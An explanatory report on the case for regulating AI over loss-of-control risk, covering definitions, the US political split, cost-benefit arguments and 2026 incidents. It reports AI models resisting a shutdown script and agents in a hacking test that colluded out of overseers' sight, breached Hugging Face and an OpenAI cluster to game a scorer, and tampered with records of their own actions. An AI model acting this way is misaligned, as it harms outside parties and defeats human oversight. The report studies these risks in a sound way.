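# Should AI be regulated because humanity might lose control of it? The argument and the political divide

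## What loss of control means and what is being argued about

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Some politicians, executives and researchers want governments to regulate AI now to prevent this. Others think the danger is unproven or overblown, or that new rules would mainly help China pull ahead.

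In the United States the disagreement sharpened in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that his colleagues in the field "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Within a week President Donald Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to dpa-AFX's *Trump Dismisses AI Safety Fears As 'hoax'*. In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that several bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, were circulating in the Capitol, with no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Trump, who has objected to anything that might slow the industry, can veto whatever the new Congress passes.

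### What counts as losing control

The definition above follows the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed the definition by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union uses a broader definition in its Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with its AI law. The code describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

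Suppose a company needs an afternoon to stop a program that no longer responds to the stop command. This is arguably a loss of control under the EU's wording but not under the 2026 report's, because the company regained control easily. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether anyone lost control. Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, found the same variation when it compared definitions across the AI literature and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It proposed a scale instead, running from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

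Loss of control is also distinct from extinction. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems need not be catastrophic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes outcomes of an irreversible loss that vary in severity, up to the complete marginalisation of humanity, but are all permanent.

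Loss of control differs from both misuse and ordinary malfunction. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account has full control of the tool, and the harm comes from the fraudster's intent. A chatbot that invents a court case has malfunctioned, but its user can correct it or close the window. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside reliability problems of this kind, but they distinguish it because the systems would have to use much greater capabilities than today's in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. The line between loss of control and misuse is less clear. Someone might instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that machines should be free of it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the possible causes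 of loss of control.

### Sudden and gradual loss

In a sudden loss of control, AI systems resist correction and people fail to stop them in time. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions, all of which would have to hold. The systems need the capability to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing from monitors, carrying out long plans, or copying themselves to other computers. They need a propensity to use that capability against their overseers. And people must have deployed them in a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud servers or permission to run code and move money. A customer-service chatbot with none of these permissions is unlikely to cause a sudden loss of control, however capable it is. Researchers in this field speak of "deception" and "resistance", but Bengio and colleagues define such capabilities by a system's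 outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether it is conscious.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives could gradually cost people their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if there is no single breakthrough in AI and no AI system is hostile or resists control. A firm hands a decision to an AI system because the system is cheaper or better, and its competitors have to follow. After enough such steps, nobody can take the decisions back without wrecking something everyone depends on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version in the labour market, in which capable AI spreads and displaces people from paid work, leaving them unable to afford basic needs.

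*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that the gradual story has its own weakness, because it assumes that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their place. A society in that much trouble might stop funding the data centres or vote to shut them.

Bengio and colleagues call the two forms "active" and "passive", and their chapter on loss of control covers only the active one. The pairs of terms do not match exactly, because a system could in principle work against its overseers slowly over years.

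### The terms of the debate

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a system can learn something they didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing system to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. The system had played perfectly in training, so the researchers could not tell from its score whether it had learned to get the coin or to go to that spot.

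A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026. Legislators need a more precise criterion than "most capable", so they often use a compute threshold, which means a law applies to models trained with more than a set number of operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26. This number is easy to check, but it measures the computation used to train a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

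An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer terminal. A plain chatbot asked about a trip writes an itinerary, while an agent opens the airline's site, compares the fares and pays. Agents matter here because when they make mistakes, they take wrong actions rather than just write wrong answers. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

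Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human cognitive ability in most fields. A system that outdid the best physicists, lawyers and programmers at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Some bills use different definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Sanders of Vermont and Casar, a House Democrat, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes this definition considerably broader, since it includes systems that are only as good as people. The test in a British bill, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, is whether a system could seriously damage national security through its capability to displace or circumvent human authorities, not whether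 it matches human performance.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which in turn do the same. For example, a model might design a better training method for its successor, which then finds a better one still. In an essay that Business Standard reported in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave AI's growing ability to build its next generation as a reason to slow down. If this cycle runs quickly, people have less time to notice and correct a misaligned system.

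### Where the idea came from

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) raised the prospect of machines dominating mankind, and Alan Turing cited it when he spoke of machines taking control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made the argument that people now make about alignment. He wrote that a machine may act too fast for anyone to gather the information needed to stop it, so its makers had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they "really desire". He gave the example of a bottle factory that follows its instruction to maximise output until unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good added that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that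 an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That first machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed these ideas into a book-length case, and later writers either elaborated or resisted its scenario of a sudden takeover. In 2023 several hundred AI researchers signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Politicians also took up the matter that year, and in November governments met at Bletchley Park and issued a joint declaration that named issues of control among the risks of the most advanced AI.

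### The ladder of possible rules

Proposals for dealing with the risk range from promises to bans. The table lists them from least to most restrictive for developers.

| Rule | What a developer has to do | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Keep its own promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it | The accord that Trump and six chief executives signed in September 2026 | AP |
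| Disclosure | Publish how it assesses and limits dangers | California's SB 53 | Bengio and colleagues |
| Incident reporting | Notify the authorities when something serious goes wrong | Part of SB 53 and of the EU's Code of Practice | Bengio and colleagues |
| Third-party audit | Let an organisation that it does not control check its safety claims | Compulsory audits for all frontier developers, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports | AP |
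| Approval before release | Wait for a regulator's permission | Review of models by a new federal agency | Sanders and Casar |
| Temporary pause | Stop advanced development until some condition holds | A halt until that agency is running and has set its rules | Sanders and Casar |
| Permanent ban | Never build or deploy a given kind of system | A ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison | Sanders and Casar |

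A legislature can adopt these measures in any order, and one bill can combine several, as the Sanders–Casar proposal does. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which has the same aim but is unlikely to pass because private members' bills rarely become law.

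What a rule requires is a separate question from whether anyone can enforce it. The September accord provides for external auditors, but only on a voluntary basis. Under the Trump administration, developers also let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release through a voluntary partnership, according to the Washington State broadcaster TVW. So the United States already has oversight that resembles the middle of the ladder but has only the legal force of the bottom.

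It is uncertain how effective voluntary commitments and disclosure laws are. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which include if-then commitments. OpenAI, for example, says it would halt further development of a model that reached its "Critical" level of danger until the safeguards met a set standard. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they note the lack of standardised outside audits. They think it is too early to judge the disclosure laws in detail.

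Proposed pauses differ mainly in what would end them. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, wants to halt all frontier development, and its director told AP that this would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good law. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes a separate Sanders bill, which would freeze data centre construction until laws curb its harms, including climate damage, higher utility bills and lost jobs. A person could therefore support that freeze without worrying about loss of control.

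The ladder as a whole acts on developers and their models, which suits a sudden loss of control better than a gradual one. Auditors can test whether a model evades its monitors, but they can't easily test whether a country has handed over too many decisions to models that each passed their audit. Much of what *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes for gradual loss is managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's basic needs are met.

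American lawmakers also disagree over whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. Preemption means a federal rule overrides state law. "Floor preemption" overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one and leaves stricter ones in force. Full preemption overrides the stricter ones too, so combining it with a weak federal rule could leave developers with lighter duties than they have now in states such as California.

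### Two poles and the ground between them

Safety-first is the position that binding limits on advanced AI should come before speed, even if they reduce profit or the national lead somewhat. Sanders is close to this position, as is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group. Its Aaron Scher told TVW that the field is trying to build superintelligence and "we don't know how to do that safely". Competition-first is the position that staying ahead of rivals, above all China, should come before new limits on developers. Trump is close to this position. A person can hold it without dismissing the risk, for example because they think an uncontrolled Chinese system would be worse than an American one.

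Most people in the dispute fall somewhere between the two poles. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, yet he wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Others accept that AI needs oversight but distrust the proposed rules. They fear regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage, for example by adding duties that only large companies can afford. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the takeover risk overblown, but told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will come to mediate everything people read.

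## The argument that the risk justifies regulation

Someone can believe that AI might escape human control and still oppose every law meant to prevent it. To justify a law, supporters of regulation also have to show that companies will not deal with the danger on their own, and that a particular rule would reduce it enough to outweigh the rule's drawbacks.

Four premises support the claim that there is a danger:

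1. AI systems may come to exceed people at most tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals that their developers intend.
3. Many different goals give a system a reason to resist correction.
4. People may fail to detect the problem, or to reverse it, before it causes a catastrophe.

Three more support the claim that companies will not deal with it unaided:

5. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.
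6. Liability after the fact cannot repair an irreversible loss.
7. Rivals punish a company that slows down alone.

### Capability and training

The premise about capability is a forecast, and some of the people making it sell AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that coming models could automate AI research. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim, then unverified, to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude chatbot. But the premise is only that systems *may* come to exceed people. Anyone who rejects it has to be confident that they won't, which is also a forecast.

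Training is hard to get right because developers can reward only what they can measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which a program was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same failure in a far more capable system, which is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal, as happened with the game-playing system that ignored the coin after it was moved.

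Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the argument, thinks such examples show little about modern systems. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would consider infecting everyone if it were a superintelligence with Russell's goal. Its answer was no, with an explanation. He argues that a system trained on text about nearly every subject does not need its goals spelled out as crudely as a game-playing program does.

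This is a good reply to the tomato experiment, but a weaker one to the premise. A con artist understands what his victim wants and cheats him anyway. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also poor evidence of what an agent will do hundreds of steps into a task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could very likely have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* quotes the journalist Fareed Zakaria, who traces the attack to ordinary virtues, because OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful.

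Thorstad's stronger point is that misalignment has to be extreme to cause a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but doesn't need to be regulated. A catastrophe requires a system that cares so little about people that it would disempower them to get something else. Experiments have shown many small misalignments, but he knows of none nearly that severe.

### Why a system might resist correction

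Arguments that small misalignments could lead to large ones usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI could therefore try to preserve itself even if nobody had built in a survival instinct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A robot sent for coffee has some reason to stop people from switching it off before it delivers the cup, and some reason to stop them from changing its goal.

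Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses its own. He accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system could have several goals too, and some could restrain the others.

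Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to formalise the idea mathematically. In a simplified case, a system can reach three outcomes, one of which is being off, and ranks them by value. In four of the six possible rankings, the top outcome requires the system to stay on. With a hundred outcomes, only one of which is being off, the share rises to 99%. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version, in which most ways of reassigning an agent's values among outcomes favour keeping options open.

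Thorstad's main objection is that training does not change values at random. Most random changes to a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but this tells us little about how likely that person is to become one. He also applies the counting method to a case in which the off state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, where the system counts sheep and can never leave. By the same count, most systems would enter the network. Either that is right, and developers have an easy way to make systems safe, or it is absurd, and counting outcomes is a poor guide to what systems will do.

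A different proof, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), makes no assumption about how common various goals are. He showed that if an agent's preferences meet six conditions and it expects a better result from staying on, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, responds with the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, because it prefers obeying once there is a command. Much therefore depends on whether developers can reliably train a similar preference into a system, and on whether that preference survives when the stakes for the task are high.

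*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends instrumental convergence against another critic, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, yet concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". That seems a fair assessment of the premise. As worded, with "a reason to resist", the premise holds for systems that pursue goals over time, but only observation can show how often that reason outweighs a system's other goals.

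### Whether people could notice and stop it

The most common reply to this argument is that people could switch the system off. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on both sides of the debate, records optimists giving this reply and also hoping that rival AI systems would keep each other in check.

In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to carry on with the problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google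 DeepMind then explained to three leading models *how* to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

Much of the effect therefore looks like confusion between two instructions. Nothing harmful was at stake, and the models date from 2025. But the researchers were watching for exactly this behaviour, which made it easier to catch. People have to notice that something is wrong before they can decide to switch a model off. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that as models become more powerful, it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

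Switching a system off may also come too late to help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. If agents wrecked a country's payment system, shutting them down would not restore it.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight properties that could let a system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and self-copying. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. The verdict is not an estimate of probability, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Deception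 had the broadest support. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and the two studies of self-copying contradicted each other. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so a stronger verdict would have suited their institute better.

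### Why companies might not deal with it

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders, such as smoke from a factory, an externality. An executive whose AI company wiped out humanity would die too, but almost all of the harm would fall on other people. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) explains that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. Someone who expects to earn $50 million from a new model might therefore accept that risk out of self-interest, while everyone else would face the same risk without the payment.

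Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and chief executives, whose careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take this kind of risk.

The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make the company pay, but catastrophic harms, as Common Dreams puts it, "cannot be paid for after the fact". After an extinction, no one would be left to sue. Lawsuits also work badly when people survive but the damage exceeds what the company owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion does $50 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a fiftieth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm a reason to take only a fraction of the care needed.

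Liability can still help prevent a catastrophe if the same flaw causes smaller accidents first, because the resulting lawsuits might push companies to fix it. The premise is therefore strongest for catastrophes that happen without much warning.

A company that spends an extra six months on safety may lose its customers and its best researchers to a rival that doesn't. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains that AI executives say only the government can slow them down, while the government leaves the pace to the market, and that both cite the race with China. The executives' claim may be true even though it is convenient for their companies. A national law would bind all domestic rivals equally, but it would not bind foreign ones.

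### Weighing the risk against the cost

Even if all seven premises hold, they don't say which rules are worth having. A simple test is whether

r × p × L > C

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, *r* is the share of that probability the rule removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is what the rule costs, including any benefits of AI that it delays.

This one route to catastrophe requires all four danger premises to hold, so its *p* is roughly the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. A person who gives each premise 47% gets a *p* of about 5%, while one who gives each 10% gets 0.01%. Neither position sounds extreme, yet the first *p* is about 500 times the second. The table applies the test to both positions, using invented values for *r* and *p* and assuming the loss of all 8.2 billion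 people alive.

| | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without the rule (*p*) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Share of it that the rule removes (*r*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the rule prevents a catastrophe (*r* × *p*) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lives lost in a catastrophe (*L*) | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Expected deaths averted (*r* × *p* × *L*) | 41 million | 82,000 |

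"Expected" means an average over the possible outcomes. In Illustration A, the rule has a 1 in 200 chance of saving everybody, and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

Suppose that the rule delays by one year a set of medical advances that would save a million lives annually. *C* is then a million deaths plus the rule's monetary cost. The rule easily passes in Illustration A but fails badly in Illustration B, because there the delay causes twelve times as many deaths as the rule prevents on average.

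Jones, an economist, calculated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk. He multiplies three quantities that roughly correspond to *r*, *p* and *L*. The first is the effectiveness of the spending, set at 0.01, which means that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. The second is a 1% risk, and the third is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The product is 1.8% of GDP. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. The case for spending fails mainly where the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%.

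However, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI, so his *C* includes money spent on safety but nothing for delay. He also offers his effectiveness figure only as plausible.

Growiec and Prettner count the lost benefits by asking what risk of immediate extinction a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the planner would accept a 45% risk if extra consumption keeps adding to welfare without limit, because enormous wealth could then make up for it. If the gains level off, the planner would accept only 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner think the second assumption fits most studies of how people treat risk. Two people who agreed on *p* could therefore disagree about whether to build advanced AI at all. The figures come from comparing building it with never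 building it, so they matter more for a permanent ban than for a three-month audit.

### Tiny and invented probabilities

Critics object that *L* is so large that the test can justify almost anything. If a probability of 0.01% isn't enough to pass the test, an advocate can add trillions of future people to the loss until it is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little the man believes the stranger, some promised reward is large enough for the expected value to favour handing over the wallet.

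The judge Richard Posner ran a calculation of this kind for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) sets out his inputs. He put the research benefits at $2.1 billion, the cost at $1.7 billion, the chance of catastrophe at one in a million over ten years, and the loss from a catastrophe at $500 trillion. The expected loss is therefore $500 million, which turns a gain of $400 million into a deficit of $100 million. But if his estimate of the loss were a quarter smaller, the collider would be worth building. Posner plucked the figure for yearly research gains "out of the air", and his value for a human life depended on assumptions that themselves depended on other assumptions.

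This objection makes two complaints, that the probabilities are tiny and that they are invented. The first has a good answer. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that societies routinely act on one-in-a-million risks. Buildings plausibly collapse at a rate of about one per million structures a year or less, yet people praise a careful inspector even though any single inspection almost certainly prevents nothing. Even in Illustration B, the chance that the rule prevents a catastrophe is one in 100,000, ten times as high as the risks Lewis describes.

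People who defend AI safety work often reply instead that *p* is not small. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* observes that researchers in the field give figures such as 10% or 50%, never one in a sextillion. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks the relevant probability is the chance of making a difference, not *p*. If an asteroid were certain to hit the Earth and nobody could deflect it, *p* would be 100%, but a deflection programme would still be a waste of money. He still thinks the critics are wrong, because even one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe isn't that small. A legislature's chance should be considerably larger.

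Invented numbers are a more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such estimates are speculation presented as measurement. Their criticism applies equally to estimates of 5% and 0.01%. Averaging many experts' guesses doesn't obviously help if none of them has a sound way of guessing.

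One way around this is to calculate how large *p* would have to be for a rule to pass the test. For the rule that causes a million deaths through delay, with *r* at 10%, the answer is about 0.12%, or one in 820. A legislator then only has to judge whether the risk is above roughly one in a thousand, which is much easier than judging whether it is 2% or 20%. The threshold is far lower for a disclosure rule that imposes little burden, and far higher for a permanent ban.

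Legal scholars disagree about how to respond to a possible catastrophe when nobody can calculate its likelihood. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, because rules would hold back a technology with extraordinary benefits. Cass Sunstein usually criticises precautionary rules, but for catastrophes of this kind he favours a large margin of safety, achieved by the least costly means. For AI, that would suggest starting with the least expensive rules.

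### From a real risk to a rule that reduces it

Advocates of regulation tend to argue at length about *p* and say little about *r*, which can be zero or negative. Suppose a rule raises the risk by 2%, perhaps by driving work from careful developers to careless ones. If *p* is 5%, the rule adds 8.2 million expected deaths. Supporters who think *p* is higher should worry about this more, because a higher *p* increases the harm of a bad rule as well as the benefit of a good one.

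*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a "many muggers" reply to the stranger who wants the wallet. The reply follows an old objection to Pascal's Wager, which is that for every god who might reward belief, there could be another who punishes it. By the same reasoning, anyone who counts speculative ways a rule might save humanity should also count speculative ways it might doom it.

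A rule fails most obviously when it misses its target. A law that applies only above a compute threshold does nothing about a dangerous model just below it. A law can also require the wrong test. Uuk and colleagues found that benchmarks of situational awareness could not distinguish a model's self-knowledge from memorised answers, whereas tests of deceptive behaviour gave more robust results. If a law required a situational awareness benchmark, a company could pass it without making anyone safer.

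A rule may also direct effort at the wrong problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, while making sure they understand the existential one. Many campaigners for fairness in AI go further and regard talk of extinction as a distraction from surveillance and bad working conditions. But as Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* observes, both these campaigners and those worried about extinction want regulation. This objection is therefore mostly about what the rules should contain. Some measures also address both groups' concerns. For example, a test of whether a model can manipulate people is useful whether the manipulator is the model or a fraudster using it.

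It is harder to design regulation that avoids concentrating power. An agency that can block the training of a large model also decides who may train one, and a future government could use that authority to favour its friends. Regulatory capture could also concentrate power in companies. If only three companies could afford to comply, the country might have fewer reckless developers, but also fewer independent people able to check the developers that remain.

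A rule can be judged by which premise of the argument it would make less true. Audits can catch bad training and make failures easier to detect. A pause that binds every company removes the competitive penalty for slowing down. Incident reporting helps people learn from small failures, but Uuk and colleagues warn that the worst incidents may be impossible to detect, trace or recover from. If a bill's sponsor can't name the premise it acts on, there is little reason to set the bill's *r* above zero.

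### Existing law and the problem of measurement

Some opponents say that existing law is enough. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a company that sells a dangerous product can already be sued. Supporters of regulation reply that most of this law acts only after the harm, which is too late if the loss is irreversible. Existing law also has gaps. Computer-crime law generally depends on what a person intended, and when a company's AI agents break into another company's systems, there may be no person who intended it. As a middle course, *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes fixing obvious gaps in existing law in ways that also ease concerns about existential risk. That would cost less than a new licensing system. But it would cover only failures that someone has already thought of, and the premises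 about detection and warning concern failures that no one has foreseen.

The other objection is that regulators can't measure the hazard. Aviation inspectors know how much stress a wing can bear, but nobody has a comparable figure for a model's tendency to evade its overseers. Broadband Breakfast's *Global AI Regulation* (2026) covered a September panel whose speakers named this evaluation gap, rather than geopolitics, as the main constraint on global AI rules. Uuk and colleagues' findings largely support the speakers' view, since none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in the real world. Such evidence may never exist for the most dangerous abilities, because a responsible researcher can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads.

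Uuk and colleagues still want governments to act, by paying for realistic tests, independent evaluators and monitoring after release, without taking resources away from dangers with stronger evidence. This answers the objection for rules that produce information, such as disclosure and audits, because a regulator can impose them without already knowing how dangerous a model is. A rule that makes a model's release depend on a safety score requires a meaningful score, and nobody has one yet for loss of control. A pause or a ban avoids the need for a score but has much greater drawbacks, so its supporters have to rely more heavily on their estimate of *p*.

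## What incidents and tests of current systems show

The studies that Uuk and colleagues graded did not establish whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. In 2026, AI agents under test attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people, which gave researchers unplanned evidence from outside the laboratory. This evidence is lopsided because most of it comes from cybersecurity tests in which the agents were told to break into something.

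### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached these counts after six days at OpenAI's offices and reported them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

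Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, whereas early accounts had compared them to students stealing an answer key. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, show that they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agrees that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

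The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July, six days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The same day, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI then began stopping the tests, and it reported no effect on customer data.

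OpenAI could have noticed the problem much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. One team had seen agents using an improvised message board in late May. In early July the agents' traffic crashed an internal server. The repair happened to wipe the board, but the responders didn't know what it was, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought elsewhere, but not on these tests. It calculates that doing so would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

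The attack supports the second premise, that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. But the agents were trying to get a passing mark, so the attack does not refute Thorstad's objection that a catastrophe requires a system willing to disempower people to achieve its goals.

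The evidence on the third premise, that many goals give a system reason to resist correction, is mixed. Some agents stopped their own tasks and collected access and credentials in case these proved useful to the group, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so the rest could learn about the scorer. Agents acting as recruiters often picked those with little budget left and pressed them to take part. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-preservation.

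The attack is evidence against optimists' hope that AI systems will keep each other in check. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined in. A few agents refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". One agent paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, then carried on when another agent posted "GO".

At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents aimed to fool the scorer, not people.

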